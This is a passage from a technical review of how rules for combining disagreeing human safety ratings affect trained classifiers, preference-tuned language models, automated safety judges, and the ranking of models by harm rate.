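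Gheibi and Ghazizadeh simulated small panels by drawing 5 to 50 votes per image. In all 12 comparisons, training on one randomly drawn vote at a time came closer to the full vote distribution than training on the soft label, probably because the changing labels make memorisation harder. With five votes, the cross-entropy was 0.560 for random draws and 0.586 for soft labels. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but the method requires nothing extra. Another simple option is to add one imaginary vote for each label, which turns a 3–0 vote into 0.8 instead of 1.0.

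Careless raters distort soft labels in a different way, and adding more raters doesn't help. If a tenth of all votes are random guesses, plainly safe items will get an average of 5% "unsafe" votes. A well-trained classifier will then output at least 5% for everything, and an operator who chose a cutoff of 3% to catch rare harms would block every response. A majority vote would remove nearly all of this noise. Developers who use soft labels therefore need to screen out careless raters first, or use a reliability model despite the risk that it will discount honest dissent.

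Soft labels also matter less when the classifier only allows or blocks at a fixed cutoff. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that measures of fit to the vote distribution assess calibration rather than the quality of decisions. Suppose 52% of raters would flag an item. A classifier that outputs 48% is much closer to the true share than one that outputs 95%, but with a cutoff of 50% only the second makes the decision most raters would want. If the cutoff will never change, a developer should choose the classifier that makes the fewest serious mistakes at that cutoff, whichever labels it was trained on. Calibrated outputs are more useful when there is a third option, such as sending items scored between 30% and 70% to a human moderator.

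## Aligning language models on ratings that conflict

Developers can use raters' judgements not only to train classifiers but also to train language models to write the kinds of responses that people rated well. The aggregation rule then affects how a model behaves as well as how evaluators measure that behaviour. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* by combining the same ratings in five ways and training the same models on each version.

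### Training on preferences

Their main method was *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). Each training example is a prompt x with two responses, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. The loss is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(s(y^+) - s(y^-)\big), \qquad s(y) = \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives response y, and π_ref is the same probability for the original model. The score s measures how much more likely a response has become since training began. Both scores start at zero, so the loss starts at ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the preferred response becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.22. Many versions also multiply the difference in scores by a constant that controls how far the model moves from the original.

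Suppose three raters compare two responses, A and B, and two of them prefer A. As with a classifier, training on all three comparisons settles at the same point as training on a soft label of two thirds. The model reaches that point when A has doubled in likelihood relative to B. Training on only the majority's preference has no such stopping point. Keeping every comparison also gives clear cases more influence. At the start of training, a 3–0 split has three times as much influence as a 2–1 split, whereas the two have equal influence if only the majority's preference is kept.

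### Five ways of combining the same ratings

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate 1,761 responses from an open model without safety filtering. Each person rated five responses, so each response had about three raters. The prompts concerned gender, and some were hostile, such as a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". For some responses, the researchers told the model to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Participants rated their agreement that a response was toxic on a five-point scale, and rated four other qualities, including emotional awareness. For about 85% of responses, the raters did not all choose the same point on the scale.

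Participants rated single responses, so Ali and colleagues built preference pairs from the better-rated and worse-rated ones. They fine-tuned seven open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, then had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of new outputs from 0 to 1. The table gives the average change in this score from before fine-tuning. They don't state the size of each training set, so the last column is an estimate based on the number of ratings and the rate of disagreement.

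| Handling of disagreement | Change in toxicity | Labels available |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings kept | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Ratings averaged and rounded | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| One rater at random | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Unanimous responses only | −0.039 | about 260 |

The paper reports that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity by roughly 53% more than majority voting did. The reductions were 0.242 and 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1, an absolute difference of 0.084. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information about safety and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

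### More ratings or better labels

The comparison between all ratings and one random rater is the best evidence that the number of ratings matters. A randomly chosen rating is a fair sample of what raters said, including minority views, so the two training sets differ mainly in having three ratings per response instead of one. Training on all three ratings reduced toxicity by 0.096 more than training on one, a larger difference than that between keeping all ratings and majority voting. The extra ratings may also have lengthened training, since tripling the examples triples the updates if the number of passes through the data stays the same.

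Quantity doesn't fully explain the results, though, because averaging reduced toxicity by 0.071 more than majority voting did, and both give one label per response. But averaging doesn't preserve disagreement either. Ratings of 1, 1 and 5 have the same average as 2, 2 and 3, and both round to 2, so the label can't distinguish a divided panel from a fairly united one. Since averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, I don't think the results show that minority views made the models safer.

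 A simpler explanation is that an average uses every rating to estimate how toxic a response seems, so its labels are less noisy.

Majority voting discarded more information here than it would with yes-or-no labels. Ties were broken at random, according to the paper's supplement, and they are common on a five-point scale. Three raters can give three different answers, and two raters tie whenever they differ. The "majority" label is then one rater's answer, which helps explain why majority voting did only 0.012 better than choosing a rater at random. If answers were spread evenly over the scale, 48% of three-person panels would give three different answers. The real share is probably lower, because these panels were unanimous more often than expected by chance. Three raters answering yes or no can't tie, so the 53% figure should not be applied to ordinary safe-or-unsafe votes.

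Requiring full consensus left very little training data. A preference pair needs two labelled responses to the same prompt, so if each response independently has a 15% chance of getting a unanimous label, only about 2% of possible pairs remain. The filter also removes borderline cases, as it does in test sets.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that DPO results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred responses, and much less on the rejected ones. An aggregation rule that better identifies the least toxic responses could therefore also produce a less toxic model, whatever the raters disagreed about. Researchers could test this by comparing the preferred responses in the five training sets. They could also repeat each averaged label three times to see whether the remaining advantage of keeping all ratings comes from longer training.

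### What the toxicity scores measure

Two human experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on 50 responses and agreed with them 85% of the time on average. With so few responses, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. The check also doesn't show that the scores were equally accurate for every training method.

All seven models were "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions, whose makers had removed or weakened the tendency to refuse harmful requests, so they probably had more room to improve than an ordinary chatbot. Training on emotional-awareness ratings alone reduced their toxicity by about 0.146, as much as training on one random rater's toxicity ratings did. Any training that favours kinder responses may therefore produce much of the improvement. Pooling the toxicity and emotional-awareness data reduced toxicity by only 0.159, compared with 0.243 for toxicity data alone, so adding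 examples rated for a different quality doesn't help.

A model can also become less toxic by becoming less useful. Ali and colleagues found no general collapse in performance. Training on all the toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068 and changed accuracy on 1,000 general-knowledge questions by at most 2.5 percentage points. However, two of the models had scored no better than guessing on those questions before this training, and the researchers did not score the outputs for helpfulness.

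A model can have low toxicity without reflecting its raters' range of views. GPT-4o-mini applied one definition of toxicity to everything, and each model gave a single deterministic answer per prompt. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that fine-tuning can narrow a model's behaviour even when the reward it learns from supports a broader range of responses.

The training algorithm made a larger difference than the choice between majority voting and keeping all ratings. Ali and colleagues compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model generate several responses to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. On the pooled data, GRPO reduced toxicity by only 0.020, compared with 0.159 for DPO. This comparison is hard to interpret because the paper bases GRPO's rewards on human ratings but doesn't explain how newly generated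 responses, which no participant had seen, were rated.

### Coarser rating scales

In another experiment, the researchers kept every rater's vote but converted the five-point ratings to coarser scales.

| Scale | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five points | −0.242 |
| Three points (disagree, neutral, agree) | −0.225 |
| Two points (neutral ratings dropped) | −0.198 |

The five-point scale's 22% advantage over the binary one is again a ratio of reductions. It also partly reflects having more data, because the binary version discards neutral ratings and coarser scales lose more pairs to ties. A response rated "agree" and one rated "strongly agree" can form a preference pair only on the five-point scale. The paper reports almost the same p-value, 0.014, for the gap between five points and two as for the much smaller gap between five and three, so one of these values may be a misprint.

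None of the participants answered a binary question, and people forced to choose might not answer as the conversion assumes. But there is separate evidence that the strength of a rating is informative. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several raters say which of two responses they prefer and how strongly. When all but one rater agreed on the better response, the remaining rater was 3.65 percentage points more likely to agree too if the others' preferences were strong. The effect is small, and it doesn't show that the steps on a rating scale are equally large.

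### Training on one group's ratings

Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. For emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and those trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant, but smaller than the 0.084 gap between majority voting and keeping all ratings.

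The differences between the participants are easy to overstate. The paper's claim that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did comes from an odds ratio of 0.82. At that ratio, if a woman had a 50% chance of calling a response toxic, a comparable man would have a 45% chance. Members of the same group also disagreed a lot, with Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44.

Only 138 participants were Black, so the Black and White training sets could each have contained at most about 690 ratings of the 1,761 responses. The two sets must have covered partly different responses. All seven models learned from the same two sets, so their agreement doesn't rule out a chance difference between the two groups of raters or the responses they rated.

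Ali and colleagues describe the higher emotional-awareness scores as improvements. But GPT-4o-mini assigned those scores, and they may simply reflect the White and liberal participants' idea of emotional awareness more closely than other participants'. In a better test, members of each group would judge the outputs. Agarwal (2026) reports such a test for *PLURAL*, a dataset for teaching models different countries' values. People found the aligned responses more representative of their national values.

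Group training also needs responses that differ in ways the groups care about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied far more than the responses of 21 language models. When the candidate responses are too alike, even ratings from a large and diverse set of people can't show how their preferences differ. Ali and colleagues' instructions to answer from different perspectives probably reduced this problem.

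### Filtering by agreement in other experiments

A fair test of consensus filtering compares the filtered data with a random sample of the same size. In *RA-DPO*, Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for sexism detection. They used DPO to train GPT-4o to say whether a post was sexist, with the majority label of six raters as the preferred answer.

| Training pairs | Number | F1 |
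|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0 | 0.724 |
| Only 3–3 splits | 665 | 0.653 |
| Highest-ranked 30%, all unanimous | 1,661 | 0.821 |
| Highest-ranked half | 2,768 | 0.819 |
| Random half | 2,768 | 0.814 |
| All pairs | 5,536 | 0.821 |

The ranking, based mostly on agreement, was no better than random selection. When Wang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 554 pairs, unanimous pairs did worse than random ones (0.512 against 0.543). This supports part of Ali and colleagues' case against consensus filtering, but it also suggests that the tiny size of their consensus set explains much of its poor performance. An evenly split panel has no majority, so any single label for a 3–3 split is arbitrary, and the poor result for these splits doesn't show that disputed items are useless. Sexism detection is also easier to teach than a style of response, so a few thousand pairs may be enough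 to teach detection but not style.

*Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) had better results with consensus filtering. Training on 1,871 examples on which several evaluators agreed improved a Mistral model's performance on general instructions, though results for a Llama model were mixed. These findings are compatible with those of Ali and colleagues because the study did not concern toxicity and its filtered set was about seven times the estimated size of their consensus set.

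Removing careless raters can also help, even though it leaves less data. *Users as Annotators* (2025) estimated how attentive each user was and dropped the least attentive fifth. On one dataset, this raised the DPO-trained model's win rate against the original from 63% to 67%. Ali and colleagues had already excluded about a quarter of their recruits for failed attention checks, rushed answers or similar problems, so their success in keeping all the remaining ratings doesn't mean developers should keep careless ones.

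Attentive raters can be inconsistent too. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the typical rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the similar prompts they rated. Whether to average out such variation depends partly on the purpose of the ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) argues that developers who want to track a population's preferences shouldn't borrow procedures that treat outlying raters as noise.

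Other methods represent disagreement in the training objective. *VPO* (2024) uses vote counts to set a soft target for each pair in DPO. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains a reward model to predict both an average reward and how much raters' judgements vary. The reward model outperformed the alternatives on four datasets with conflicting preferences, and so did the language models trained with it. This is evidence that split votes can be useful for training, though the study measured general preferences rather than safety.

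All these methods treat one response in a pair as better than the other, even when both are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, with three raters per prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so choosing a single winner would discard a response that most raters accepted. Chua and colleagues attribute this to different cultural and practical perspectives, but the figure alone doesn't establish that. Raters accepted 65% of all responses, and if each rater had accepted each response independently with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have two or more majority-accepted responses. Developers could also ask raters whether each response is acceptable, and leave out pairs in which most raters accept both.

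## Checking automated judges against aggregated human labels

Most harm rates now come from automated judges, because nobody can read hundreds of thousands of responses. People label only a small sample, but developers use those labels to train the judge, set its cutoff or choose between candidate judges. The rule used to combine the human labels therefore affects the harm rate even for responses that no person has read.

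AILuminate's judges were trained on majority votes of three raters. A judge that reproduced those votes perfectly would have excellent accuracy against majority labels, but it would usually pass an output that 40% of people would flag.

The rule for combining labels can also affect which cutoff is chosen for a judge's scores. *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants for devices such as smart glasses, using GPT-4.1 to score how well each assistant understood the harm in a request. To decide what score was good enough, the researchers had three people label 225 responses. A cutoff of 3 on the five-point scale matched the majority label best, with an average accuracy of 89.4% across positive and negative cases. If the researchers had required all three people to agree that an assistant understood the harm, a higher cutoff would probably have fitted better. They chose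 the cutoff on the same responses they used to measure its accuracy, so the 89.4% is probably slightly too high.

### Forced choices and response sets

Evaluators usually choose an automated judge by combining several human ratings into one gold label per item and picking the model that matches those labels most often. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that this method can select the wrong judge when an item has more than one reasonable answer. Under *forced choice*, a rater must pick one option, whereas a *response set* contains every option the rater considers reasonable.

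Suppose ten people rate whether a reply is toxic.

| Raters | Response set | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Toxic | Toxic |
| 3 | Toxic, not toxic | Not toxic |
| 3 | Not toxic | Not toxic |

Hard aggregation of the forced choices gives "not toxic", and soft aggregation gives 0.4 for "toxic" and 0.6 for "not toxic". Soft aggregation of the response sets gives 0.7 for "toxic" and 0.6 for "not toxic". These add up to more than 1 because three raters accept both labels.

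The forced choices alone can't reveal this. In the framework, θ is the distribution of response sets that raters would give after careful thought, E is a table of their slips, and F describes how they pick one option from each set. The forced choices then have the distribution

$$O = F E \theta$$

and many combinations of θ and F produce the same O. A vote of four to six could also come from ten people who each think only one answer is reasonable.

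Guerdan and colleagues evaluate judges by how well they would do two jobs, filtering outputs and estimating how common a property is. Let s_i be 1 if at least a share τ of the response sets for output i include "toxic", and 0 otherwise. The evaluator computes s_i once from people's ratings (H) and once from repeated ratings by the judge (J). Over N outputs, the *decision consistency* C and the *bias* B in the estimated prevalence are

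$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[s_i^J = s_i^H], \qquad B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^J - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i^H$$

Suppose 20 of 100 replies are plainly toxic, 60 are plainly fine and 20 are ambiguous. On the ambiguous ones, every human annotator accepts both answers but says "not toxic" when forced to choose. Judge A accepts only "not toxic" for these. Judge B accepts both answers, as the annotators do, but says "toxic" when forced to choose.

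| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with forced human labels | 100% | 80% |
| Decision consistency | 80% | 100% |
| Bias in estimated prevalence | −20 points | 0 |

The usual validation would choose Judge A, although Judge B's response sets match people's exactly.

In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), reported 34%, based on five models that rated toxicity.

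The 31% is a maximum, and it depends on an assumption about how often a person who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. Guerdan and colleagues couldn't measure this rate because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They instead tried a range of values based on the models' own rates, which varied from 10% to 53% between models when they rated the fluency of summaries.

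The comparison also depends on counting an output as toxic if enough people find that label *reasonable*. An evaluator who wants to count only outputs that people would call toxic when they have to decide could defend choosing Judge A. The framework requires evaluators to state a definition but doesn't determine which one is right.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend telling raters what to do when both answers seem reasonable, for example by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. If that isn't possible, evaluators can collect response sets. For existing forced-choice data, 100 extra items rated with both forced choices and response sets were enough to choose judges almost as well as with full response sets. With forced choices alone, the best measure was usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the judge's distribution from the human one, which heavily penalises a judge for ruling out an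 answer that people often give.

### Correcting a judge's harm rate

An early MLCommons benchmark shows how far a judge's harm rate can be from the rate that human labels imply. For *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) collected 560,170 responses from 13 models. LlamaGuard, a safety classifier built on Llama 2, flagged 27,045 of them (4.8%). Three trained raters then labelled 660 flagged and 660 unflagged responses by majority vote.

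| LlamaGuard's label | Share of all responses | Unsafe by human majority | Implied share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 4.8% | 358 of 660 (54.2%) | 2.6% |
| Not unsafe | 95.2% | 88 of 660 (13.3%) | 12.7% |
| Total | 100% | | 15.3% |

The human labels imply a harm rate of about 15%, three times LlamaGuard's figure. Nearly half of LlamaGuard's flags were false alarms, but the harmful responses it missed affect the harm rate far more because the unflagged group is so large. On these figures, it caught only about 17% of the harmful responses.

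Vidgen and colleagues estimated LlamaGuard's accuracy on the full dataset at 85.6%, though the numbers they multiply give 85.1%. They considered this accuracy good enough for a trial version, which they said nobody should use to assess real models. But if 15.3% of responses were unsafe, a judge that never flagged anything would be 84.7% accurate.

The 15% is a rough estimate. Vidgen and colleagues took at most ten flagged responses from each combination of model and hazard, then sampled unflagged responses in the same way. Prompts about hate made up 63% of the benchmark but only about 20% of the sample. The overall rate would be nearer 8% if none of the missed responses concerned hate, and well above 15% if most of them did. Weighting each sampled response by the number of responses it represents would correct for the uneven sampling, but the published totals aren't detailed enough to do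 this.

The human voting rule also affects the corrected rate. The three raters disagreed on 193 of the 1,320 responses. If split votes were equally common among flagged and unflagged responses, counting every response with at least one flag, instead of only those with three, would raise the rate by about 15 percentage points, which is as large as the corrected rate.

With a suitable random sample from each group, the calculation in the table is a sound way to correct a judge. If the judge flags a share f of outputs, and people consider a share a of its flagged outputs and b of its unflagged outputs unsafe, the corrected rate is

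$$\hat{h} = f a + (1-f) b$$

An evaluator who checks only flagged outputs can estimate a but not b, and so can't detect missed harm.

Another method uses the judge's error rates. If the judge catches a share t of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags a share u of safe ones, a model with harm rate h gets flags on a share f = ht + (1 − h)u of its outputs. Solving for h gives

$$h = \frac{f-u}{t-u}$$

For example, if a judge catches 80% of unsafe outputs, wrongly flags 5% of safe ones and flags 8.75% of all outputs, the estimated harm rate is 5%. An evaluator can reuse error rates from an earlier study only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the new model's outputs. A judge that overlooks polite but dangerous advice would miss more harm from a model that often gives such advice.

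Prediction-powered inference, a family of statistical methods, also combines a small sample of human labels with many model labels. Guerdan and colleagues warn that these methods assume the human labels are right. The methods correct the judge's rate to match the rule used to produce the human labels, so a correction based on majority votes estimates the majority rate, while one based on a single random rater per item estimates the average vote share.

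### One judge and two human references

The choice of human reference makes a large difference in Mishra and colleagues' comparison of seven open-weight models. Their judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, flagged 163 of the 1,050 responses that two people also labelled.

| | Responses flagged | Agreement with judge | Judge's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 161 | 95.4% | +0.2 points |
| Second rater | 103 | 92.6% | +5.7 points |

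The two raters agreed on 92.6% of responses, so the judge agreed with the first rater more often than the second rater did. Of the 78 responses on which the raters disagreed, the judge gave the first rater's label to 54 and the second rater's to 24. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with people well enough to label the whole dataset. That is reasonable if the first rater's standard is right, but if the second rater's is right, the judge would overstate harm in this sample by more than half.

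The judge flagged 15.5% of the sample but only 3.7% of the full dataset of 41,944 responses, so the sample must contain an unusually large share of harmful responses. The agreement figures allow a rough correction, provided the sample is otherwise representative of flagged and unflagged responses. The first rater considered 138 of the 163 flagged responses and 23 of the 887 unflagged ones harmful. The second considered 94 of the flagged responses and 9 of the unflagged ones harmful. The corrected harm rate for the full dataset is about 5.6% by the first rater's standard and 3.1% by the second's. More than half of this difference comes from 14 unflagged responses, because each represents many others in the full dataset.

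### Language models and the DICES raters

Two raters can't show what a wider population thinks, so the large panels in DICES provide a better comparison. *Annotation alignment* compares five language models with 112 raters on 350 conversations. It measures how closely each model's safe-or-unsafe labels correlate with the share of raters who called each conversation unsafe.

| Source of labels | Correlation with the vote share |
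|---|---|
| Median individual rater | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, rating only | 0.58 |
| GPT-4, after analysing the conversation | 0.59 |
| Average of three random raters | 0.72 |

GPT-4 did better than about 80% of individual raters, but the average of three people's ratings did better still. The averages from two random halves of the raters had a correlation of 0.95, so noise in the human average explains little of GPT-4's shortfall. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may do better.

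GPT-4 tended to be more lenient than most raters about advice and stricter about bias. It passed 27 conversations that most raters called unsafe. In 17 of these, a user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and received a fairly harmless reply. It flagged 21 conversations that most raters didn't consider unsafe. In 15 of these, the chatbot had made a biased remark, such as a positive stereotype, or had responded neutrally to a hateful remark. The trust-and-safety experts in DICES differed similarly from the crowd, citing bias more often and harmful advice less often. GPT-4 may have learned standards closer to those in written safety policies, though the study did not test this.

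GPT-4's decision consistency with the majority is about 86%, but its bias is only −1.7 percentage points because its errors nearly cancel out on this dataset. The bias could be much larger for a different chatbot. GPT-4 would rate a chatbot that often gave personal advice as safer than the raters would, and one that stayed neutral when users made hateful remarks as less safe. A judge can therefore estimate one model's harm rate accurately and still compare two models unfairly.

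GPT-4 also failed to predict which conversations Black, Asian or Latine raters would find more unsafe than White raters did. The correlations between its predictions and the real differences were all close to zero. A developer therefore couldn't replace a diverse panel by asking GPT-4 to answer for each group.

### Votes among judges

Some evaluators use several judges to rely less on any one model. AILuminate combines specialised safety classifiers with general language models. Ghosh and colleagues chose the combination that missed the fewest violations and gave the most repeatable results. They reasoned that violations are rare because most models they test have had safety training, so the judges must not miss them.

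As a result, the ensemble often flags safe responses and probably overstates harm. If 1% of responses broke the rules, judges that caught 98% of those but wrongly flagged 4% of the rest would report a rate of 4.9%. Ghosh and colleagues consider the judges' errors the largest source of uncertainty in the benchmark's scores. LlamaGuard seems to have understated harm in version 0.5, so the two versions' harm rates are not comparable. MLCommons keeps the voting rule confidential so developers can't use the ensemble as a filter to get perfect scores. This also prevents outsiders from calculating how a different rule would change the results.

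Other projects require automated judges to agree. *SafeAtlas-VL*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), is a dataset for training safety filters on images and conversations about them. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o label each image separately, and the dataset keeps only images on which they agree. This probably removes many borderline cases, as requiring human annotators to agree does.

*SafeAtlas-VL* keeps the disagreement between three model judges when labelling users' requests and chatbots' responses. One judge can answer "safe", "unsafe" or an intermediate category, and the other two can answer only "safe" or "unsafe", which gives 12 combinations. Wang and colleagues sorted these into five levels of risk, using two existing datasets to check that higher levels contained more unsafe items. People who compared pairs from adjacent levels chose the higher-level item as riskier 61.8% of the time, called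 it a tie 22.4% of the time and chose the lower-level item 15.8% of the time. When the levels were further apart, they chose the lower-level item only 5.8% of the time. The levels therefore measure risk fairly well, but disagreement between three models does not estimate how many people would object.

As with human raters, shared mistakes weaken a vote among judges, and models are prone to them because they often train on similar data with similar methods. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this by asking models which of two responses was better and comparing their answers with reference labels. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the votes contain about as much information as

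$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

Better models did not have more independent errors. On RewardBench, a general test of judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The table shows results for 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

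| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 5 | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 65% | 0.32 | 1.8 | 65.3% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| All of these | 11 | 67% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 71.3% |

A majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok was less accurate than the three models were on average. Adding weaker but less similar models seems to help, although with 300 pairs each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about five points. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* similarly found that a panel of nine did not meaningfully outperform its best judge.

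Using judge models from different companies may not be enough to make their errors independent. On RewardBench, pairs of leading models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. Varying the prompt style did not change the error correlation among the open-weight judges.

However, some of the shared errors may be errors in the reference labels. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong and three judges each independently make mistakes on 3% of pairs. Each judge would appear 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.59, close to the figure for the leading models on RewardBench. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels to test this effect, the correlation rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But that test used the ten open-weight judges, whose frequent mistakes hide the effect. With safety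 labels, judges who all take the minority side in a dispute about values will also appear to make the same mistake.

Automated judges can be compared with the full distribution of human answers instead of a single correct label. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) does this for three language tasks with many human labels per item. If one randomly chosen person's label has an average squared error of J as an estimate of the vote shares, the average of m people's labels has an error of J/m. A panel of judges with error E is therefore worth J/E people. By this measure, 32 judges were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people, depending on the task. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised those figures only to 2.4 and 4.0. None of the three tasks concerned safety, and a separate check on toxic comments measured how diverse the judges' errors were, not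 how large. For estimating how people's views divide, a few more human labels per item would probably be more useful than dozens of additional judges.

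## When the aggregation rule changes the ranking of models

An aggregation rule that overstates every model's harm rate may still rank the models correctly, and a correct ranking may be enough for someone choosing between two models. But the ranking can change with the rule if raters disagree more about one model's outputs than about the other's.

### Two models under four rules

Suppose a quarter of model A's outputs are borderline, and a randomly chosen rater has a 0.3 probability of flagging each one. For 8% of model B's outputs, that probability is 0.9. Raters never flag either model's other outputs. Model A might be a chatbot that often changes the subject when a user says something false, and model B one that usually refuses harmful requests but occasionally gives dangerous instructions. Three randomly chosen raters judge each output, and the binomial formula for k-of-n thresholds gives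 the expected harm rates.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rater | 16.4% | 8.0% | B |
| Majority | 5.4% | 7.8% | A |
| All raters | 0.7% | 5.8% | A |
| Average vote share | 7.5% | 7.2% | B |

The last row is the average of the other three. An output with two flags, for example, counts as unsafe under two of the three thresholds and has a vote share of two thirds. Using the average vote share is therefore also a choice of rule, one that gives every threshold equal weight.

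The ranking still depends on the aggregation rule when there are more raters. With five raters, the any-rater rates are 20.8% for A and 8.0% for B, and the majority rates are 4.1% and 7.9%, so A looks worse under the first rule and B under the second, both by wider margins than before. With a very large panel, A looks worse if the threshold is below 30% of raters, and B looks worse if it is between 30% and 90%. Someone who wants to avoid giving any offence has reason to prefer B, while someone who mainly fears dangerous instructions has reason to prefer A.

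### When no threshold can reverse the order

Let G(t) be the share of a model's outputs whose flag probability is above t. The model's expected harm rate under a k-of-n threshold is

$$H = \int_0^1 w(t)\,G(t)\,dt, \qquad w(t) = n\binom{n-1}{k-1}t^{k-1}(1-t)^{n-k}$$

The weight w(t) is the slope of the binomial formula at t. It is never negative, because raising an output's flag probability can't make k or more flags less likely. So if model A has at least as large a share of outputs as model B above every level of flag probability, A's harm rate is at least as high as B's under every k-of-n rule, whatever the panel size. Economists call this condition on the shares first-order stochastic dominance.

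The models' ranking can reverse only if their curves cross. In the example, A's curve stays at 25% up to a flag probability of 0.3 and is zero beyond it, while B's stays at 8% up to 0.9. The weights peak at t = (k − 1)/(n − 1), which for three raters is 0 under the any-rater rule, 0.5 under a majority and 1 under unanimity. The any-rater rule therefore gives the most weight to low flag probabilities, where A's curve is higher. The average vote share weights all flag probabilities equally.

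Two rules can rank the models the same way even when the curves cross. If 60% of A's outputs were borderline instead of 25%, A would look worse under a majority vote too (13.0% against 7.8%), and would look better only under unanimity. When the curves cross once, the order can change at most once as k rises from 1 to n. If the any-rater rule and unanimity then give the same order, an evaluator can expect that order at every threshold in between.

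These reversals require borderline outputs. If every output were either plainly harmful or plainly harmless, with one flag probability for each kind, the model with more harmful outputs would have the higher curve throughout. The example has a third kind, borderline outputs with a flag probability of 0.3.

The same effect occurs in jailbreak tests, where an attack may count as successful if any of several attempts works. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested 100 malicious prompts at different temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's responses are. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but success probabilities varied much more from prompt to prompt as the temperature rose. Two temperatures with the same average single-attempt success rate can therefore have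 different success rates when only one of many attempts has to work.

Dropping disputed outputs can't reverse the ranking of two models whose curves don't cross. Raising an output's flag probability makes the filter more likely to keep it as unsafe and less likely to keep it as safe, so the harm rate among the kept outputs can only rise.

Reweighting raters by group can reverse the order even then, because it changes the flag probabilities. Suppose all women and no men flag 15% of model C's outputs, while all men and no women flag 20% of model D's. With equal numbers of women and men, each flagged output has a flag probability of 0.5, and D looks worse under every threshold up to 0.5. If an evaluator gives women 60% of the weight, C's average flag probability is 0.09 and D's is 0.08, so C looks worse.

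Evaluators with real votes can check for reversals by counting how many of each model's outputs received at least one flag, at least two, and so on. If both models have the same number of outputs and one has the higher count every time, no threshold reverses their order on that panel.

### Real models under several rules

Few tests of this kind have been published, and the most direct one uses automated judges. *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on Korean prompts with images. One part of the benchmark adapts general risks from an English-language test, and the other covers sensitive topics in Korean society. Two judges, GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-235B, labelled every response, and the main results count a response as harmful if either judge flagged it. The paper also scores the same responses under three other rules.

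They compared the rankings with *Kendall's tau*. For a ranking without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

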